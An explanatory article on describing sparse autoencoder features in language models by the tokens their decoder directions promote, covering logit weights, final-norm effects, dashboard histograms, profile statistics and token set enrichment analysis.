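# Describing sparse autoencoder features by the tokens they promote

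## Sparse autoencoder features and the two ways to describe them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a language model into many separate components, called features. Researchers use the features to work out what a model is computing, and sometimes to change what it writes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Someone who saw only the sentences would probably label the feature "business competition", and someone who saw only the output would label it "war". Together, the sentences and the output suggest a more specific reading, that the feature has to do with figurative war, as in "trade war"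 or "bidding war".

Most labels for SAE features are based only on the text that activates the feature. Descriptions of how a feature affects the output are less common, although a rough one takes only a single matrix multiplication, which gives a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token of its input into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream. The layers alternate between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier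 tokens, and feed-forward layers (or MLP layers), which process each position by itself.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding 1 to a single token's logit therefore multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7.

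Output-based description depends on the fact that each vector a layer adds to the residual stream contributes separately to every token's logit. If we ignore the rescaling that most models apply just before the unembedding, this follows because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Neurons tend to be hard to interpret, although they are the obvious units to study in a neural network, because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons,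 and that the overlap causes little interference because only a few concepts are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover the separate concepts.

It does so in two steps. Let x be the vector of activations at one token position, for instance the residual stream after layer 10. The SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function σ that leaves most entries of z at zero. The second line is the decoder, which computes x̂, an approximation of x, from the few nonzero entries of z. The vector z is much longer than x. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The Llama Scope dictionaries have about 32,000 and 128,000 features, which makes them 8 and 32 times as wide as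 the activations they decompose.

There are several choices for σ. The plainest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK keeps the K largest entries and drops the rest, and JumpReLU drops every entry that falls below a learned threshold. With ReLU, the training procedure minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁

The left-hand term measures how badly the SAE rebuilt x. The right-hand term adds up the activations in z and so penalises the SAE for using many features at once. A larger α gives fewer active features and a poorer reconstruction.

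A feature is one entry of z together with two vectors. Row i of W_enc is the encoder direction of feature i: its dot product with x, plus a bias, decides whether the feature activates and how strongly. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction, d_i for short. Written out feature by feature, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

A feature with an activation of 3 contributes three times its decoder direction. The activation varies with the text, but the direction is fixed after training. Researchers can therefore study what a feature contributes without running the model on any text, but they need a corpus to find out when it activates.

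So a feature has a reading side and a writing side, and "when does it activate?" and "what does it do?" are separate questions. Not every SAE gives the two sides separate vectors. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used one vector for both, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature and the direction that defines it to be nearly the same. (They saw no loss of performance on residual stream data, but some on MLP data.)

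Even then the two questions have different answers, because activation depends on the text so far and the effect concerns the next token. One of the features that Cunningham and colleagues examined activates almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the residual stream, the logit that fell the most was that of "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in possessives and in "let's". They also found apostrophe features for other contexts, such as "they'll" and "won't". "Apostrophes" is a fair label for what activates this feature, but it fits the other apostrophe features almost as well, and a reader needs the "s" to tell this one from the others.

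A standard SAE is trained to reconstruct activations using few features, and its training objective doesn't include the model's output. A feature could in principle track a regularity in the text that the model never uses, and nothing guarantees that the feature's effects on the output will make sense to a human reader. Bricken and colleagues argue that because these effects played no part in training, a sensible effect is independent evidence that the feature is real. Shu and colleagues describe an exception, "end-to-end" SAEs, which are also trained to keep the model's predictions the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

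### Labels from text, and steering

Researchers usually label a feature according to the text that activates it. They run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask another language model to summarise what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues then scored each label by having a language model use it to predict the feature's activations on other text, and correlating the predictions with the real activations. The first five features in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The label "legal terms and court case references" sounds convincing but scored 0.19.

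The SAE features beat the alternatives by less and less in deeper layers, and hardly at all in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues offer a few possible reasons, including that SAEs may work less well there and that features late in the model are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, which the labeling procedure had no access to.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the same feature can get different labels depending on which dataset the activating text comes from. They also cite earlier work on neurons that GPT-4 had labelled from activating text, which found that the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts in their labels. A label can therefore accurately describe when a component activates but be a poor guide to what amplifying it will do.

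The distinction matters in practice mainly for steering, which means changing a model's output by intervening on its activations while it generates text. One way to steer is to add a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream. Another is clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value regardless of the text. If the feature's current activation is z_i and the chosen value is c, clamping adds (c − z_i)d_i to the activations and leaves the rest unchanged. Setting c to zero removes the feature, which is called ablation. Bricken and colleagues prompted their model with the numbers from 1 to 10, "pinned" a feature for Arabic script at its highest observed value, and sampled the continuation. Across the features they pinned, the generated text matched their interpretation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to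 Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite that work as the precedent for their own clamping. All of these interventions use the decoder direction. The encoder direction, and everything a text-based label describes, matters only for calculating the feature's current activation.

### Where the output-based idea came from

Researchers were interpreting a model's internal activations as predictions of the next token before SAEs were applied to language models. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed the "logit lens", which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the final one, to see which tokens score highest. The method assumes that intermediate layers represent things in roughly the same way as the final layer, which is sometimes false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from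 Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes part of the problem to "representational drift", a gradual change from layer to layer in how the model represents the same thing.

The logit lens decodes the whole residual stream at once. To describe a single component, one has to decode only what that component adds. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, did this for feed-forward layers. They pointed out that such a layer computes a sum of the form

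f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

where each "key" k_i responds to some pattern in the input, and the matching "value" v_i is the vector that the layer adds in response. This is the same read-then-write structure as an SAE, with keys in place of encoder directions and values in place of decoder directions. (The parallel still gets attention: *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the case, as its title announces, that the layers' own vectors come close to SAE features in interpretability.)

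Geva and colleagues examined both the keys and the values in a 16-layer model. Graduate students looked at the 25 passages that most activated each of 160 keys and found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. For the values, the researchers multiplied each vector by the output embedding, which plays the role of the unembedding matrix, and compared the top-ranked token with the token that came next in the passage that most activated the key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 on the match rate rose to 3.5%. Random guessing would have matched 0.0004% of the time, because the vocabulary had about 270,000 entries. One value in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that most activated its key, such as one ending "owing in large part". The researchers thought that the lower layers might not use the same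 representation as the output, in which case decoding them this way gives nothing useful.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the output side. It splits a value vector's effect on a token into a static score and a coefficient. The static score is the dot product of the value vector with the token's embedding, and it is the same for every input. The coefficient is the activation of the key, which changes with the input but is the same for every token. As long as the coefficient is positive, it doesn't affect the ranking of the tokens, so the ranking depends only on the weights. The same split applies to an SAE feature, where the decoder direction determines the scores and the activation is the coefficient.

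Their annotators then read the 30 top-scoring tokens for each value vector in a sample and marked those that shared a concept. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "sushi" and "bar". Across the sample, 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 55% in the 16-layer model fitted a concept, compared with 16% and 23% for random vectors. The random baseline matters when judging any tidy list of promoted tokens, because people evidently find patterns in noise fairly often. Geva and colleagues argue, however, that their figures are too low because annotators had to interpret word fragments without context. They also tried an early form of steering, in which raising the weights of just 10 value vectors in GPT-2 cut the toxicity of its text by almost half.

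Bricken and colleagues extended the calculation to SAE features in 2023, using a one-layer transformer. Their Arabic feature is a clean example. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The feature's output scores are near zero for most tokens in the vocabulary and much higher for a small, separate group, which consists of Arabic characters and the fragments that combine to form them. A feature for DNA sequences likewise promotes strings such as "AGT" and "GCC".

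Bricken and colleagues chose these features because they are easy to analyse, so they also ran a broader test. They had Claude write a description of each feature from its activating text, and then judge from that description whether the feature promotes a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 58% for the same test on neurons. So in this model, the text that activates a feature can be used to predict a good deal, but far from all, of what the feature promotes. A one-layer model is also close to the best case for describing features by the tokens they promote. No later layers stand between the feature and the output, so its effect on the logits is nearly linear, which is one of the reasons they give for choosing such a model.

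The two descriptions agree for the Arabic and DNA features, so either would do, but they differ for the war feature. It isn't obvious which case is typical in a model with dozens of layers. Which features give a readable list of promoted tokens? When a feature has both descriptions, how do they differ? Which description better predicts the text a model produces when the feature is used to steer it?

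## From a decoder direction to a list of promoted tokens

To find the tokens that a feature promotes, take its decoder direction d, compute the dot product of d with each token's vector in the unembedding matrix W_U, and sort the vocabulary by the result. The logit weight of token t is

w_t = u_t · d

where u_t is the row of W_U that belongs to t. The promoted tokens are at the top of the sorted list and the suppressed tokens are at the bottom. In the smallest GPT-2 this takes 50,257 dot products between vectors of 768 numbers, or about 39 million multiplications. The matrix product W_U W_dec gives the logit weights of every feature in the dictionary at once.

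### Why the product measures an effect

A feature with activation a adds a·d to the residual stream. Later layers add more vectors to the stream but don't overwrite it, so a·d is still one of the terms in the sum at the end. If r stands for all the other terms, and the model applied the unembedding straight away, the logits would be

W_U(r + a·d) = W_U r + a·W_U d

The feature adds its activation a times its logit weights W_U d to the logits. This direct effect excludes anything that later layers do in response to the feature.

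Most models normalise the stream just before the unembedding, which mainly means dividing it by a number s that measures how large its entries are. If we hold s fixed, the direct change in the logits is

(a / s) · W_U d

so the division scales all of a feature's logit weights by the same factor.

A toy model with three dimensions and four tokens shows what this does to the output. Let d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The token "war" has the vector (1, 2, 0), so its logit weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Suppose that s is 2 and that, without the feature, the model gives "the" a probability of 97% and each of the other three tokens 1%.

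| Token | Vector | Logit weight | Probability without the feature | With activation 3 | With activation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | (1, 2, 0) | 2.2 | 1% | 20.7% | 84.6% |
| trade | (2, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 1% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| the | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 97% | 74.1% | 11.2% |
| peace | (1, −1, 1) | −0.2 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The logit weights of "war" and "trade" differ by 1. At activation 3 the feature therefore widens the gap between their logits by 3 if there is no normalisation, which multiplies the odds of "war" over "trade" by e³, or about 20. With s = 2 the gap widens by 1.5 and the odds rise by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. In general, the feature multiplies the odds of token A over token B by

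exp(a(w_A − w_B) / s)

A feature adds to the logits in proportion to its activation, so its effect on the odds is exponential. Doubling the activation squares the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds. Going from 3 to 6, for example, raises the odds of "war" over "trade" from 4.5:1 to about 20:1.

Weak activations therefore have very little direct effect on the output, which is convenient because they also tend to be the hardest to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens it responds to are in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5.

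The table also shows that a promoted token doesn't always become more likely. When the activation doubles from 3 to 6, the logit of "trade" goes up by another 1.8, but its probability falls slightly because "war" gains much more.

### What the final norm does to the list

Dividing by s can't reorder the tokens, but the final norm has other parts that can. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which turns a vector x into

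g ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / s + b

Here mean(x) is the average of the entries of x, s is their standard deviation, and g and b are learned vectors called the gain and the bias. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Llama and Gemma models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that doesn't subtract the mean or add a bias, and in which s is the root mean square of the entries.

The gain stretches some dimensions of the residual stream and shrinks others. With a gain of (2, 0.5, 1) in the toy model, the logit weight of "war" would drop to 2.0 and the weight of "trade" would rise to 2.4, so "trade" would top the list. The usual remedy is to "fold" the gain into the unembedding, which means multiplying each column of W_U by the matching entry of g and using the result in place of W_U.

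Centring d also changes the ranking. Its average entry is about 0.47, and subtracting that leaves roughly (0.13, 0.33, −0.47). The logit weights become 0.8 for "war", −0.2 for "trade", −0.67 for "peace" and −1.4 for "the", which moves from third place to last. The change is this large only because the toy model has three dimensions. Centring removes one dimension, the direction in which all entries are equal, and GPT-2 has 768.

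Software can make these choices without the user noticing. In TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research, the older model loader folds the norm into the neighbouring weights and centres them by default. The loader that the developers recommend as of version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. Multiplying W_U by d can therefore give different token lists for the same feature, depending on the loader. The developers note in the documentation page *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* that the same folding function works for RMSNorm, which has no bias or centring, if the user switches off the options for both.

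During a real forward pass, s depends on everything in the residual stream at that position, so it can't be computed from the weights alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the final norm to the feature's vector alone, then multiplying by W_U. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses the same calculation as part of a method for interpreting features from model weights, without any text. The result is the logits the model would produce if the residual stream contained only the feature's vector. The feature's direct effect also approaches these logits under extreme steering. As the activation grows, a·d dominates the rest of the stream and s grows in proportion, so the logits level off.

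For RMSNorm, this shortcut leaves the order of the tokens exactly as it would be in context, because it only divides d by a different positive number. It does change the size of the logit weights. It puts all features on a common scale, so a feature with a short decoder direction looks as strong as one with a long direction. Applying LayerNorm to d in full also adds the bias b, which contributes the same amount to a given token's score for every feature. The bias isn't part of any feature's effect and can alter the ranking, so it is cleaner to leave it out.

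Liu and Deng acknowledge that norming each feature alone is an approximation, and they tested whether it changes their rankings for attention, though not for token lists. An attention head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at other positions to decide where to draw information from. Liu and Deng scored how strongly each feature takes part in these comparisons in the next layer, with and without the norm. Across 128 heads in eight layers of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlations between the two sets of scores averaged between 0.90 and 0.985 for queries and between 0.88 and 0.98 for keys, depending on the layer.

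So the norm makes little difference to which features rank highest for attention. But the test only compared it with using no norm, and the norm the model applies in context would have been a harder comparison. Liu and Deng explain that using the in-context norm would mean running the model over a corpus, which their method is meant to avoid. Mathematically, the choice of norm doesn't affect the order of a token list. It remains unclear how well a feature's logit weights, computed without running the model, estimate the size of its effect on real text.

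Bricken and colleagues list three ways in which logit weights could overstate what a feature does:

- The weights may be so small that, even after multiplying by the activation, they barely change the output.
- The feature may activate only where other features make its promoted tokens extremely unlikely.
- Treating the norm as linear may be a poor approximation.

They checked their Arabic feature by setting it to zero on real text. This made the model worse at predicting tokens in Arabic script, and more so where the feature had been more active. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. They concluded that none of the three problems arose in their one-layer model.

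### Only differences between logits matter

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so a token's logit weight, including its sign, is meaningful only relative to the other tokens' weights. In the toy model, "the" has a logit weight of exactly 0, but its probability falls from 97% to 74% when the feature activates.

Bricken and colleagues deal with this by shifting each feature's logit weights so that the median is zero. The median in the toy model is 0.6, so the shifted weights are 1.6 for "war", 0.6 for "trade", −0.6 for "the" and −0.8 for "peace". A positive weight then means that the feature promotes a token more than it promotes the typical token. Subtracting the mean instead has much the same effect. Neither shift changes the order of the tokens or the differences between their weights, which determine the odds.

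With the median at zero, half of the vocabulary has a positive weight, which is about 25,000 tokens for GPT-2. In practice, "promoted" refers only to the tokens with the largest positive weights.

### Tokens with long vectors

The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as on the angle between them:

u_t · d = ‖u_t‖ ‖d‖ cos θ

The length of d is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect their order, but the length of u_t does. A token with a very long vector gets a large logit weight, positive or negative, from any feature that points even slightly towards or away from it.

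Suppose we add a fifth token to the toy model, a meaningless string with the vector (3, 1, 6). Its logit weight is 2.6, which puts it above "war". But its vector is about 6.8 units long, compared with 2.2 for "war", and most of that length lies in the third dimension, where the feature has no component. If we rank by cosine similarity instead, "war" comes first with 0.98, followed by "trade" with 0.54 and the meaningless string with 0.38.

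This can be a problem in real models because their vocabularies contain tokens that hardly ever occur in the training text. Training constrains the vectors of these tokens only weakly, so they can appear in the token lists of unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues exclude extremely rare and unused tokens from their logit weights, and suggest that these may resemble the "anomalous tokens" other researchers had found, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp".

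Ranking by cosine is another way to deal with long vectors, but it ignores their length, while the model computes logits with dot products. A feature can change a token's logit by a lot because the token's vector is long, and a cosine ranking leaves that out. The cosine is better for finding tokens whose vectors point the same way as the feature, which may be closer to what a reader means by the feature's "concept". For describing the feature's effect on the output, the dot product with rare tokens removed seems the better choice.

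### Encoder or decoder, embedding or unembedding

Like the unembedding, the embedding matrix W_E has one vector per token. The model puts these vectors into the residual stream at the start. Each feature has an encoder and a decoder direction, and either direction can be compared with either matrix, so each feature has four possible token lists.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared all four by having a language model describe each feature from each list, then testing whether the description could predict what activates the feature. In this test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. It fails if the feature activates on none of the ten sentences, so scores can fall well below one half. The table gives the share of descriptions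 that passed, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Decoder, unembedding | Encoder, unembedding | Decoder, embedding | Encoder, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B (52 features) | 0.44 (0.31–0.58) | 0.38 (0.27–0.52) | 0.52 (0.38–0.65) | 0.29 (0.17–0.42) |
| Llama-3.1 8B (64 features) | 0.27 (0.17–0.39) | 0.14 (0.06–0.25) | 0.20 (0.11–0.31) | 0.16 (0.08–0.27) |
| GPT-2 small (24 features) | 0.29 (0.12–0.50) | 0.25 (0.12–0.46) | 0.25 (0.08–0.46) | 0.21 (0.08–0.42) |

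The decoder scored higher than the encoder in all six like-for-like comparisons, although with so few features the intervals overlap every time. The results for the choice of matrix were mixed. With the decoder, the embedding scored higher than the unembedding on Gemma but lower on Llama and GPT-2. With the encoder, it scored lower on Gemma and GPT-2 and slightly higher on Llama. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore ran a larger comparison of the two matrices, using only the decoder. The unembedding scored 0.41 against the embedding's 0.37 on Gemma-2 2B (260 features), 0.14 against 0.12 on Llama-3.1 8B (320 features) and 0.20 against 0.13 on GPT-2 small (120 features). The intervals overlap here too. On Gemma, for instance, they run from 0.35 to 0.47 for the unembedding and from 0.31 to 0.43 for the embedding.

 

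Gemma 2 and GPT-2 have "tied" embeddings, meaning they use one matrix to both embed and unembed tokens. On those two models, both variants start from the same token vectors, so any difference in score must come from how the calculation handles the norm, or from chance. On Llama-3.1 8B, the only one of the three with separate matrices, the variants scored 0.14 and 0.12.

The test is also an odd way to choose between the variants, because it measures how well a description predicts the feature's input, while the list is meant to describe its output. The better argument for pairing the decoder with the unembedding is that it matches what the model does. None of the other three combinations corresponds to a feature's effect on the next token.

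Pairing the encoder with the embedding has a separate use, because a token whose embedding points along a feature's encoder direction tends to activate that feature when it appears in the input. Liu and Deng keep this pairing for that reason, using the encoder list to describe what a feature recognises and the decoder list to describe what it predicts. They point out that setting a feature to zero can test only the decoder list, because it removes what the decoder writes without changing what the encoder detects.

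How much the two lists differ depends on the model and the SAE. If the embeddings were tied and the encoder and decoder directions were identical, the lists would match except for the effects of the norm. Liu and Deng measured the cosine between the two directions and found an average of about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B, but about 0.55 in the early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was well below the Gemma values at every depth and the embeddings are untied, so the two lists can differ much more.

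### SAEs trained on other parts of the model

So far d has been a vector in the residual stream, but researchers also train SAEs on activations inside a layer. The formula changes only if the layer transforms those activations before adding them to the stream.

The output of an MLP layer does, because the model adds it directly to the stream. A decoder direction from an SAE trained on MLP outputs therefore has the right number of dimensions and the right meaning, and W_U d still works. (Gemma 2 normalises the output of each MLP and attention layer before adding it. An SAE trained on the output before that step would need a correction for the extra norm.)

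The same goes for the output of an attention layer, provided that the SAE was trained on the final output. Some SAEs are instead trained on the concatenated outputs of the separate attention heads, before the model combines them with an output matrix W_O. For these SAEs, the logit weights are W_U W_O d.

The hidden activations of an MLP layer are the values of its neurons, and a decoder direction there has one entry per neuron. This is the case in the work of Bricken and colleagues, whose model has 512 neurons. They first multiply d by the MLP's output weights, W_down, which convert neuron activations into a vector in the residual stream, and then apply a linear approximation of LayerNorm and the unembedding. Leaving out the norm, this gives

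W_U W_down d

Skipping W_down would usually cause an error because the dimensions don't match. The mistake is more dangerous in a model where they happen to match, because the calculation would run and return a meaningless list of tokens.

### How a dashboard shows the result

Most people who look at logit weights see them on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) describes the feature pages, or "dashboards", made in collaboration with Neuronpedia for more than 300,000 features of GPT-2 small. Each dashboard shows how often the feature activates, examples of text that activate it, and three displays based on its logit weights. Two of these list the tokens with the highest weights ("positive logits") and the lowest weights ("negative logits"), and the third is a red and blue histogram of the weights for the whole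 vocabulary.

These numbers come from the weights of the model and the SAE, so they don't include the feature's activation or the value of s on any particular text. Multiplying a number by the activation and dividing by s, as in the toy example, gives only the feature's direct effect on the token's logit. A token with a positive logit of 1.2 on a dashboard therefore doesn't gain 1.2 logits whenever the feature activates.

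Bloom and Lin describe feature 6649, from the residual stream SAE at layer 8, as fairly typical. Its histogram looks roughly like a bell curve with a few outliers on the right. The outliers are tokens related to statistics, while the negative logits don't form a recognisable group. Bloom and Lin report that negative logits are often uninterpretable, and that it is rare for both ends of the list to make sense.

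Bricken and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the bulge in the middle. They trained two copies of their model from different random starting points and found an Arabic feature in each. Arabic tokens had high logit weights in both copies, but the weights of the other tokens, clustered around zero, were largely unrelated between the two. They suspect that these small weights are interference. The model would do best with weights of exactly zero for irrelevant tokens, but this isn't possible because features in superposition share dimensions. If they are right, a small positive or negative logit weight is almost no evidence of what the feature is for.

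The lists of top tokens can also be too short to show what a feature promotes. The tokens listed under feature 89's positive logits each consist of a space and two capital letters, so a reader of the dashboard would probably conclude that the feature promotes only tokens of that form. Bloom and Lin split the histogram into all-capitals tokens and the rest, and found that the feature also promotes many all-capitals tokens of other lengths. The examples of activating text supported this broader reading, since the feature improved the model's predictions before all-capitals text in general.

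## Which features have a meaningful token profile

A feature's token profile is its full set of logit weights, one for every token in the vocabulary. Sorting any profile puts some tokens at the top, whether or not they have anything in common. Nobody can read through hundreds of thousands of profiles, so researchers have looked for statistics that pick out the meaningful ones. Some describe the shape of the histogram of weights, and others compare the top tokens with each other.

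### Standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis

Bloom and Lin summarise each histogram with three statistics. The standard deviation, σ, measures how far the logit weights typically lie from their mean, μ. The other two are

skewness = average of ((w_t − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((w_t − μ) / σ)⁴

where both averages run over the whole vocabulary.

Skewness measures how lopsided the histogram is. Cubing keeps the sign, so a group of tokens far above the mean makes the skewness positive and a group far below makes it negative. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from extreme tokens. The fourth power drops the sign and gives outliers more weight, so a token ten standard deviations from the mean counts 10,000 times as much as a token one standard deviation away. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*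 (2026) follows the convention of subtracting 3 so that the normal distribution scores 0, which makes its kurtosis figures 3 lower than Bloom and Lin's would be for the same profile.

All three statistics depend heavily on how many tokens a feature promotes. The table shows their values for an idealised feature that raises every token in a set by 1 and leaves the rest of GPT-2's vocabulary at 0. The first three set sizes come from Bloom and Lin's counts.

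| Promoted set | Tokens | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No space at the start | 17,122 | 0.47 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| All capitals | 2,775 | 0.23 | 3.9 | 16 |
| "-ing" verbs | 1,873 | 0.19 | 4.9 | 25 |
| Any ten tokens | 10 | 0.01 | 71 | about 5,000 |

Promoting a large set of tokens gives a high standard deviation and a low kurtosis, and promoting a handful gives the reverse. Suppressing the same set instead would change only the sign of the skewness. In real profiles, however, most of the weights form a bell curve around zero, which moves the skewness closer to 0 and the kurtosis closer to 3.

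None of these statistics takes into account which tokens have the large weights. Ten unrelated tokens produce the same kurtosis as the names of ten planets and moons. Rare tokens with very long vectors could also raise the kurtosis of a feature that has nothing to do with them.

### Four kinds of profile

Bloom and Lin borrowed their classes of features from research on neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, and looked for neurons that activate on the same text in every copy. Between 1% and 5% of neurons met their standard, depending on the model. They then calculated each neuron's logit weights, just as one would for an SAE feature, and found three recurring shapes:

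- Prediction neurons promote a coherent set of tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged. They have high kurtosis and positive skewness. One of them promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- Suppression neurons push a coherent set down, so they have high kurtosis and negative skewness. One example suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two, promoting one part and suppressing the other. They have a high variance. One promotes tokens that start with a space and suppresses those that don't.

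Almost all of the universal neurons in the later layers had one of these shapes. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the model until the very end, where suppression neurons abruptly became the more common type. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Surprisingly, the suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token is one they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years tends to activate just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines several prediction and suppression neurons to get a better-calibrated estimate. If SAE features behave the same way, a reader shouldn't infer from a list of suppressed tokens that the feature is active where those tokens are unlikely.

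A nearly flat profile can also be misleading. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had the smallest spread of logit weights in the model, although its weights were among the largest. Gurnee and colleagues found that it writes a large vector mostly at right angles to the token vectors. This increases s, the number the final norm divides by, which shrinks the differences between all the logits. Setting the neuron to higher values made the next-token prediction less certain but mostly preserved the ranking of tokens. They also found cases where a higher activation made the prediction more certain, so the full mechanism may be more complicated. Logit weights leave out changes in s, so they can miss an effect like this entirely.

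Bloom and Lin computed the three statistics for SAE features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, plotted them, and inspected features from different regions of the plot. They describe four classes of features.

| Class | Statistics | What the features do |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High skewness, standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.07 | Promote sets such as digits, all-capitals tokens or verbs of one form |
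| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Appear to suppress sets of tokens |
| Partition | High standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis | Divide the vocabulary by whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter |
| Local context | High kurtosis, low standard deviation | Promote a few specific tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |

Feature 4467 is a partition feature, and its dashboard shows little about what it does. Bloom and Lin split its histogram by whether each token starts with a space and found that the feature promotes tokens that don't. Those tokens make up a third of the vocabulary, so a list of the top ten could hardly show the pattern.

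The names don't mean exactly the same thing for features as they do for neurons. Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons have high kurtosis, for example, but Bloom and Lin's suppression features have low kurtosis. Bloom and Lin aren't sure there is a clear boundary between suppression and partition features, and suggest that suppression features may be partition features that apply in narrower contexts.

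The paper doesn't set exact thresholds for the classes, measure how common each one is, or examine other layers in detail. It says only that the outliers in a typical profile, like that of feature 6649, "often" form a recognisable group, which could mean a third of features or nine tenths.

### Testing a profile against sets of tokens

To find out which tokens a feature promotes as a group, Bloom and Lin adapted a method from biology. Gene set enrichment analysis tests whether a known set of genes, such as those involved in insulin signalling, is unusually active in a tissue sample. Token set enrichment analysis does the same with tokens and logit weights:

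1. Assemble a library of token sets that features might plausibly promote. Bloom and Lin used character patterns ("all digits", "starts with a capital letter"), parts of speech from an automatic tagger, and the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls.
2. Rank the vocabulary by the feature's logit weights.
3. Go down the ranking from the top and keep a running sum. Add to it at each token that belongs to the set, and subtract from it at each token that doesn't.
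4. Score the feature by how far the running sum gets from zero.
5. Look for features with unusually high scores, and check each one by splitting its histogram into tokens inside and outside the set.

Suppose the vocabulary has eight tokens and two of them are in the set. Going down the ranking, the running sum increases by 1/2 for each member and decreases by 1/6 for each non-member, so it ends at zero. If the members rank first and third, the sum goes from 0.5 to 0.33 and up to 0.83 before it falls back. If they rank fourth and eighth, it drops to −0.5 and never rises above zero. A high positive peak therefore means the set's members are concentrated near the top of the ranking.

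Bloom and Lin tested the 5,000 layer-8 features with the highest skewness. The best match in their tests of verb forms was feature 5382, which scored very high for verbs ending in "-ing". The feature promoted most of the 1,873 tokens that the tagger had put in this set. The clearest exceptions were "Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the tagger had mislabelled as verbs, so the feature's profile was a better guide to "-ing" verbs than the tagger's set.

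Feature 2896 scored high for boys' names and low for girls' names, so an automatic label would have been something like "promotes boys' names". But the common boys' names weren't its most promoted tokens. Titles such as "Mr" and less common male names also ranked high, and the ten most suppressed tokens were strongly female. The feature often seemed to activate on punctuation after "he" or "his". It appears to be about gender more generally, and names are only part of what it promotes. The test could only match the feature to sets in its library, which had no set for masculine words.

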